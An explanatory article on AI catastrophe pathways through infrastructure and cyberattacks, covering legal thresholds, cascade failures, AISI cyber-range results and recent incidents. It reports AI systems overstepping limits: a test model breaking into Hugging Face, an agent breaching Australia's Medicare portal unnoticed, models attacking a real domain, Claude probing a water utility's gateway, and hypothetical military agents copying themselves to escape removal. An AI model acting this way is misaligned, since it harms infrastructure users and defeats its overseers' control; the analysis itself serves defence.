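# How AI could cause catastrophe through infrastructure, finance, robots and cyberattacks

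## What counts as an AI catastrophe and how a pathway leads to one

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, harm on the scale of a major disaster. Much of the writing on the subject deals with biological weapons, but AI could also cause or help cause a catastrophe through the systems that modern life depends on: power grids, waterworks, factories, banks and exchanges, vehicles and robots, and the computer networks that connect them.

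Software produces text, numbers or commands, which cannot physically hurt anyone on their own. These outputs cause harm only when something acts on them, such as a valve, a circuit breaker, a payment system or a person who follows bad advice. Whether software can cause a catastrophe therefore depends at least as much on the equipment it is connected to as on how capable it is. It also depends on how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, and legislators, companies and researchers disagree widely about that.

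### Where the line falls

A catastrophic outcome is harm above a stated threshold of deaths or financial loss. California set one such threshold in SB 53, a September 2025 law on "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, which legislators introduced through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to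 the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states lowered the number of people in their thresholds to 50 but kept the $1 billion figure. A California State Assembly committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as setting the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's act also started at 100, and that figure still appears in summaries such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The figure of 50 is therefore a drafting choice with little scientific significance.

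OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a far higher bar in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also deal with many smaller harms. The original version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same dollar figure but put the human toll only at "many individuals", and it expressly included existential risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI committed to changing the framework, but two weeks later it was still using the existing version when it gave its model Astra the top rating, Critical, for cybersecurity.

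OpenAI also uses the lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. There, a catastrophe means more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident, so an accident with 300 deaths would count under this framework but not under OpenAI's other one. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that the two frameworks may define catastrophe differently, since this one serves legal duties and the other serves the company's own risk management.

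Researchers often mean something even larger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. That threshold includes people who are affected but survive, so the chapter can use the 1918 influenza as an example even though it killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive.

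| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in AGORA's copy | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York RAISE Act, final version (New York State Senate) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
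| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world's population affected | No figure |

The thresholds in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about sixteen million, so a probability of "AI catastrophe" means little without its threshold.

### Deaths and dollars

A threshold with one half for people and one for money measures two different kinds of harm. A release of toxic gas at the edge of a small town could kill sixty people and leave nearly every building intact, which would pass the state laws' threshold for people with almost no property damage. Malicious software that wipes the computers of several thousand companies could cost billions and kill nobody, or nobody an investigator could name. Deaths from a late ambulance or a closed ward are hard to trace to a computer failure,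 so a death threshold tends to miss indirect harm. A money threshold gives more weight to rich places, where the same damage to the same number of houses costs more.

The ratio between the financial and human thresholds also varies by definition. The state laws' thresholds of $1 billion or 50 people work out to $20 million of property damage per casualty. OpenAI's higher bar, on its lowest natural reading of $200 billion or 2,000 people, works out to $100 million. The drafters presumably never meant these figures as prices, but the difference means that a purely financial disaster must be larger, relative to a deadly one, to count as severe under OpenAI's definition than to meet the state laws' threshold.

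Definitions also differ on which financial losses count. California's law does not treat a fall in the value of equity as damage to property, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and New York's act has its own section on loss of equity. If AI trading systems cut the value of shares by a trillion dollars in an afternoon, the fall itself would not count in California, but money stolen from bank accounts during the confusion would, because the statute covers intangible property. The crash could count under OpenAI's wording, which is "economic damage" with no such exclusion. Blackouts raise a similar difficulty because much of their cost is lost business, and a court would probably have to decide whether that is "loss of property".

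The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. Ten thousand thefts of $200,000 each total $2 billion, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold.

The state definitions also require a frontier model to have done one of three things. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These definitions seem to exclude a blackout caused by a hacker who used a model as an adviser but typed every command personally, even if the blackout killed hundreds of people. They also seem to exclude the failure of a small, purpose-built control model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. These limits may suit a law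 that regulates a handful of large developers, but as a general definition of catastrophe they would leave out much of what could go wrong in infrastructure.

### Disasters with and without a recovery

All the thresholds in the table measure size. Grey and Segerie make a separate distinction based on permanence, between catastrophes from which people can eventually recover and existential ones, after which humanity never regains its full potential.

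*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three existential outcomes. The first is human extinction, in which no humans remain alive. The second is irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen without any deaths and in conditions of material comfort.

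A month-long blackout across a continent could kill a great many people, but it would still be recoverable if the survivors could repair the grid. Evidence that AI could cause such a blackout is therefore not yet evidence that it could cause human extinction. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction also has to explain why people all over the planet, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to adapt.

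### The machinery between software and harm

Almost every organisation has an office network for email, payroll and customer records. When it fails, people lose data, money and time. A waterworks or a steel mill also has operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. When that fails, a pipe can burst or a furnace can stop.

Operational technology relies heavily on the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that opens valves, runs pumps and switches machines. It repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a short stored program and sets its outputs, often many times a second. One line of the program might start a pump when the water in a tank drops below two metres, and another might stop the pump at four. The controller cannot check whether an instruction is safe, so if someone changes the four to forty, the pump will keep running after the water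 passes four metres.

Engineers used to keep such equipment separate from office networks. Many companies have since connected the two so that managers can see production figures and suppliers can do maintenance remotely. These connections give an attacker a route from an ordinary office computer towards the machines, but the attacker must still break into the controllers. Even control of a pump may do little if a mechanical relief valve, which runs no software, opens when the pressure rises.

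An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In a common design, a language model receives the goal and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. Ordinary software executes the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. This loop can continue for hours. A chatbot's wrong answer about a pump doesn't affect the pump until somebody acts on it, but an agent with permission to change the pump's settings can act on the error itself. What an agent can do therefore depends on its permissions as well as its skill.

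AI models are nonetheless becoming more skilled at cyberattacks. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model with this rating as able, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI lists the hacking of military or industrial systems among the catastrophes that could follow from this level of ability.

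### First causes

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, an extortion gang might use an AI agent to look for a way into a hospital's network.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The system fails or meets conditions it wasn't built for. For example, a grid operator's forecasting model might badly underestimate demand during a storm unlike anything in its training data.

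In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop or correct it. Constantin (2026) reported a small example in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it was not monitoring the model at the time. The harm from the break-in was far below every threshold in the table.

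Others sort the causes differently. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators refer to malicious uses and malfunctions, and include loss of control among the examples. Grey and Segerie divide risks into misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects, and they treat accidents as making all three worse. Although accidents do mix with the other causes, as this scheme recognizes, they need their own category if the purpose is to find out what would stop the harm. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, helps against an extortion gang but doesn't help a grid operator who has a bad forecast.

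The line between an accident and a loss of control is not sharp. An agent told to cut a factory's energy bill might switch off an alarm that keeps interrupting its work, though nobody intended this. That is an accident if the staff notice and switch the alarm back on, but it becomes a loss of control if the agent has also changed the settings so that they can't.

### How harm grows

Most failures stay small, but sometimes one direct act can cause a disaster. For example, a single false command could open a valve and release a toxic cloud over a town. This can only happen at a site that already holds enough energy or poison to kill many people, and such sites tend to be the best protected.

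Harm can also become large through common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share the same weakness or supplier. For example, one faulty update could stop the controllers in a hundred power stations on the same night. If each station has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. But the chance that all hundred fail on the same day is 10^-200, or effectively zero, if the failures are independent, and 1% if they all come from one shared flaw. The average therefore doesn't show the risk of losing every station at once. Shared weaknesses can also undermine safeguards. Two independent alarms that each fail one time in a hundred fail together one time in ten thousand, but if they depend on the same sensor, the second alarm may add almost no protection.

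In a cascade, one failure causes the next through the links between systems. For example, a power cut can stop the water pumps, and a hospital with its own generator then has to close for lack of water. How far a cascade spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. In the simplest model, if that number, *r*, is below 1, a single initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − *r*) failures in total, including the first. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the model sets no limit on the expected total, and the cascade stops only by chance or when nothing is left to fail. Real networks are less uniform than this, but they too can seem robust for years and then, after a modest increase in the links between them, fail on a scale that nobody has seen before.

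Buying equipment from several suppliers protects against common-mode failure but does little to stop a cascade. Stopping a cascade requires spare capacity and a way to quickly cut the links through which it spreads. A single event can easily involve both kinds of failure.

### From cause to loss

A pathway is the chain of steps from a first cause to a large loss. The general sequence is cause, access, effect, spread, failed safeguards and recovery. A hypothetical example shows how these steps fit together.

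A company with forty waterworks hands its pump schedules to an AI agent to save electricity. One night a supplier changes the format of the sensor data, which makes empty tanks look full. This accident is the cause. The agent has access because the company lets it send settings straight to the controllers. If it had only been able to advise an engineer, the failure might well have stopped there. The effect is that pumps stop and pressure in the pipes falls. It spreads in both of the ways just described, because the same misreading occurs at all forty sites and the loss of pressure then shuts hospitals and food factories.

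A barrier is anything that can stop the pathway at one of its steps, early or late. Examples are a low-pressure alarm, a fixed limit in the controller that restarts the pumps whatever the agent sends, and a night shift that knows how to run the plant by hand. If any one of these works at every site, the result is only a logbook entry. For a catastrophe, they all have to fail at many sites on the same night. That is much more plausible if the alarms read the same faulty data and the company has laid off the night shift because it is satisfied with the agent.

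Each step in a pathway needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki also argue. A test in which an agent breaks into a controller is evidence about access, but it doesn't show whether the pumps would stop, whether other sites would fail too, or whether anyone would be there to operate the equipment by hand.

Recovery is the last stage in the chain, but the company has to prepare for it before anything fails. A city can go six hours without water and suffer only a minor disruption, but six weeks would bring epidemics, an evacuation and probably a change of government. The same initial failure could cause either outage, and the difference could depend on whether there were spare pumps in a warehouse and people who knew how to fit them.

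## Cyberattacks carried out by AI systems

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, alter or disable computers without their owner's permission. It can cause large losses even when it doesn't control any physical machinery. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused severe and prolonged disruption for individuals and the wider economy, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's account of the yearly report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In late 2026 an AI-powered hack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

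Cyberattacks can also give attackers access to other systems. Power grids, stock exchanges and warehouse robots all take commands over networks, so anyone who wants to misuse them from a distance must first get into the network. Many pathways to catastrophe therefore require an intrusion, and a tool that makes intrusions easier makes all of those pathways somewhat more likely.

### The stages of an intrusion

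Security specialists often divide an intrusion into seven stages, following the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The attackers first study the target to learn which of its computers face the internet and who works there. They prepare software that exploits a weakness, then deliver it, often with a deceptive email. If the software runs, they have a foothold and try to gain wider permissions. Next they make sure they can get back in, then open a hidden channel for sending commands. They carry out their goal, such as stealing files or shutting something down, only in the last stage.

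Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, found AI tools that could already carry out every stage of a cyberattack except the last with little or no human help. The gain is easiest to see at the start, because studying a target and writing a convincing email are mostly reading and writing. A language model can quickly do research that used to take analysts days. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units use such models to sort through stolen mailboxes and translate documents. AI also helps in the middle stages, where much of the work is programming.

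Dubber and Lazar called the last stage the weakest. An attacker inside an unfamiliar network has to work out which of several thousand machines matters, and when to act. AI systems had done well in hacking contests by 2025, but real networks lack the clear goal and rules of a contest.

According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations started in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a poorly protected remote-access service. AI makes searching for such openings faster and cheaper. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without changing attackers' aims.

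### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested whether advanced AI models can carry out multi-stage cyberattacks without human help. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control network and requires seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders.

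AISI first tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none of them finished either range. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers there, so the range barely tested its skill with industrial equipment.

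Small differences in reliability matter more in long attacks. If a model completes each step with probability *p* and cannot recover from a failure, it finishes 32 steps with probability *p*^32, which is 3% when *p* is 0.90, 27% when it is 0.96 and 60% when it is 0.984. In real attempts a model can try again after a failure, so its chances are better than this, but the calculation helps explain how models could fail to finish a cyber range for a year and a half and then start finishing it after a fairly modest improvement.

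By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the networks were still undefended and that the models again started inside them. The newer Mythos Preview's six successes on the company network, up from the earlier version's three, are weak evidence of improvement by themselves, because a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The industrial result was more of a departure, since no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

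AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the collection, which has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

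AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security agencies recommend and, unlike earlier ranges, contained no weak path for the models to find.

Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy test, AISI reported in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours cited in many headlines was the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6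 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at 95% confidence, but even that would be far more reliable than anything AISI had seen in the spring.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The simulated computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and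 GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise".

The setup error spared the models some of the early work of getting in, but this probably matters less than it seems to, because human criminals already do that work every day by the four familiar routes. The absence of defenders is a larger gap. If a model needs fifteen hours, a security team has fifteen hours to notice it, and AISI did not test whether a team would. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. In remarks reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift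 in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve on it. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much more a human attacker could do with the model than with ordinary tools.

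Tests on real software and hardware produced weaker results. The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could find previously unknown flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% on hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean that it can break into every well-built system.

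### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most criminals don't have access to a frontier model with its safeguards off, but they can still use AI to carry out damaging attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers took software meant for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its network, and ran it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Some organisations lost services and others suffered break-ins, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

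None of the weaknesses was new. Many existed because organisations had put off maintenance for years, and the NCSC warned that an agent can find in minutes what nobody had noticed in years. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* links the rise to free testing agents that became available this year for anyone to download.

On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is evidence of what attackers want to reach, but it does not establish that they have reached it, because targeting includes failed attempts.

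Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest, and a single break-in at a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports. Even so, an eightfold increase is hard to explain by better reporting alone.

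Some recent break-ins had no human attacker. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay is at least as worrying as the breach, because nobody can contain an intrusion they don't know about, and three months would be enough time for a more harmful one to spread.

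A month later, OpenAI models attacked a real target during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. CyberScoop reported that a configuration mistake had connected the exercise to the public internet, and that the models found and exploited a real domain, wrongly treating it as part of the test. This was an accident, because the models were doing their assigned task but nobody had meant them to do it outside the test. The same configuration mistake would have been harmless with a model that was bad at hacking.

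### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Cyberattacks have always required skills that few people have. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) treats skill as the real weapon in cyber warfare, because a method of attack tends to stop working once people know about it and fix the flaw. If AI agents provide the skill, almost everyone could gain abilities that only the richest states had.

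The attacker also has an advantage because a defender has to protect every computer, while an attacker may need to break into only one. If each of 500 computers has an independent 1% chance of having an unrepaired weakness, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. A human intruder might not find it, but an AI agent that can check all 500 for a few dollars very likely will.

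Defenders can use the same tools before attackers do, because they have the source code and plans of their own systems, and a software maker can search for flaws before release. One repair can then protect every customer from a flaw that an attacker could have exploited many times. According to techUK, the pilot of the NCSC's Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to look for flaws in British government code, found hundreds of potential issues, some of which may not have been real flaws.

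AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. One model found a chain of weaknesses through which an ordinary user could have reached other people's data, and the search cost less than £150. AISI has since fixed the problem. The whole project used less than £1,000 of computing, but that figure understates the effort involved. The most experienced engineers had to sort the important reports from the noise, and their attention became the bottleneck.

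The balance between attack and defence seems to depend mainly on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws AI finds. A large cloud company can fix a flaw in its own software everywhere within hours, which is the speed the NCSC now recommends. A small waterworks may run equipment that is hard to update or too old to support modern protections, and may have nobody to read a list of several hundred possible flaws. AI could easily make the cloud company safer and the waterworks more vulnerable in the same year, which would be bad for infrastructure because much of the old equipment is there.

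Defenders also have a head start while the strongest models remain under their developers' control. Safeguards on those models are imperfect but useful. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about one in ten such attempts would succeed, but a single answer is far from a complete intrusion, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

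Refusals offer little protection once a comparable model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, run it privately and train the safeguards away. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, estimates the delay at six to seven months. The NCSC, citing AISI, puts it at four to six months and expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Web browsers can be updated within half a year, but replacing the controllers in a country's power stations takes much longer.

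### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws take years to repair even when well-resourced people find them first. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement, which says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

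Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves where they come from, using mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer that receives an update checks its digital signature to confirm that the manufacturer sent it. Someone who could forge these signatures could pass off harmful software as a legitimate update. Because banks, governments and equipment makers rely on the same few cryptographic methods, a serious flaw in one method could cause failures across otherwise unrelated organisations at the same time.

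The companies claimed much less than that. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how practical an attack would be. A weakness can reduce the work of breaking a code by a factor of a thousand and still leave the code impractical to break.

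The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, since a flaw can threaten the most sensitive secrets, or everyone in a few years, without endangering ordinary users this month.

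This is good evidence that defenders can make such discoveries before attackers do. The companies told the US government before they told the public, and both have moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But two laboratories made these discoveries independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies noted that other countries have laboratories too. Secrecy gives everyone else some time to switch, and owners of equipment that has to run for decades will probably be the slowest.

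### Military AI agents

Criminals usually want a victim who can pay, so they have some reason to limit the damage, whereas a state preparing for war may want to cause as much as it can. Dubber and Lazar argue that states will build fully autonomous agents for cyber warfare, and that losing control of one could plausibly cause a catastrophe. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of what they call catastrophic. When they wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent.

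They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water systems, because threatening mass disruption is a way to coerce an adversary. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates without orders after an enemy has destroyed the government or cut it off from its networks. This would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Each state would also fear falling behind, and might deploy an agent before testing it properly.

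The second part of the argument is that such an agent could be hard to remove if it escaped its operators' control. Unlike a malfunctioning robot, which eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, software can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that spreads its copies, or the separate parts of one large model, over computers in many countries and replaces any that defenders remove. Defenders could not be sure they had found them all, and getting rid of the agent might mean rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications.

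Critics might expect such agents to be too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret networks more easily than a battlefield because networks follow precise rules, and that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 with no intelligence at all. Critics might also object that large models would be conspicuous when they moved, but Dubber and Lazar note that thieves have repeatedly copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without being detected in time. They also doubt that a treaty would work, since states can't easily verify one and code leaks more easily than uranium.

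The tests of 2026 have strengthened part of this case. Dubber and Lazar thought autonomous decision-making was the main missing piece, and the Astra models, given only a goal, made the decisions for a complete intrusion on Zero Energy. There is much less evidence for the part about survival. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread over distant and unreliable computers would run slowly, and they expect practical versions to lag current capability by a few years. A frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, and the owners, who pay for the electricity, may notice the extra use. The 2017 worms could spread so widely partly because they were only a few hundred kilobytes.

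An agent that survived would still have to cause physical damage in many places. Dubber and Lazar say more about how it would persist than about how it would defeat the protective equipment in a power station. Their remedies largely aim to limit such damage. They propose dividing networks into separate segments, so that an intruder in the water system can't reach the electricity supply, and keeping manual controls and paper records that no software can alter. Security agencies have recommended most of this for years, but operators have often put it off because of the cost. These measures would work just as well against a criminal gang or a misdirected test agent, so operators have good reason to pay for them even if they doubt the threat from rogue military AI.

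## Physical damage through industrial control systems

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and software that keeps a physical process, such as water treatment or refrigeration, within chosen limits. AI models have become good at breaking into computer networks, including a simulated industrial network on which AISI tested them. To cause physical damage, an intruder also needs the engineering skill to work out which command would harm which machine and to overcome the equipment that protects against that harm.

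### The control loop and its safeguards

In a chemical plant, a programmable logic controller might keep a heated tank near a target temperature by reading a sensor and opening or closing a steam valve. Operators watch the process on screens, where they can change the target or control the valve themselves. In a large plant, the screens usually belong to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from many controllers and sends commands back to them.

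Plants where a fault could kill people normally also have a separate safety system. It has its own sensors and controller, and it shuts the process down if the temperature passes a fixed limit. A mechanical relief valve may back it up.

After reaching the controller, someone who wants to overheat the tank must therefore still find the stored value that moves the steam valve, among perhaps thousands, and hold it at the level they want while the control program keeps correcting it. They must also keep the operators from noticing, perhaps by falsifying the screens, and defeat the safety system. Many changes to a controller would not overheat the tank, because they alter an irrelevant value or the program overwrites them a fraction of a second later.

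In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents could use an industrial controller to cause a physical effect. They connected four commercial controllers to four simulated processes, such as a heated vessel and a group of linked tanks. Agents built on five models had an hour and 100 actions to push each process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds. Each agent started with network access to the controller, a description of the process and some live readings, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered.

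The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31%. In 98 runs they failed to read any valid data from the controller. In 137 runs they changed a value that the control loop used, but 62 of those runs still failed to produce the lasting effect. With the heated vessel, for example, just turning up the heat would not work, because the agent had to keep the temperature above 130°C but an automatic trip forced the vessel to cool if it went above 135°C.

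Results differed greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and succeeded in 38 of those. The other four models together changed a relevant value in 97 runs but succeeded in only 37 of them. The best model therefore rarely failed to turn a changed value into a physical effect, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. However, the processes were simplified simulations with no operators to step in, and in many real plants, exceeding a limit for thirty seconds would do little more than set off an alarm.

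The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, built something closer to a whole factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), AI models given only the network's address ranges achieved all eight of the firm's attack objectives. In one run, the attack moved from the outer edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a single gateway with open connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified.

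Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but the models often found another route. In one run, a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The test's rules required human approval before any physical action, so the test is better evidence that AI can get into position to cause damage than that it would correctly choose a damaging action without help.

### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole a large amount of data. Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine the intrusion at the Monterrey metropolitan area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

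The attacker used commercial AI models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and produced structured reports in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. A separate program for controlling the hijacked computers went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days.

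The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between plant equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, but it recognised the gateway and rated it a strategically significant target. The attacker had shown no interest in the water supply before then and no real knowledge of how such plants work. Nobody had asked Claude to look for a way into the plant, though picking out important machines is a normal part of surveying a network.

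Claude noticed that the gateway's login page asked for only a single password. It read the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* attributes this to the utility's decent password practices, and says the attacker had ordered the attempt after learning about the gateway. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further. Even with a correct guess, the attacker would still have had to work out what the equipment behind the gateway did.

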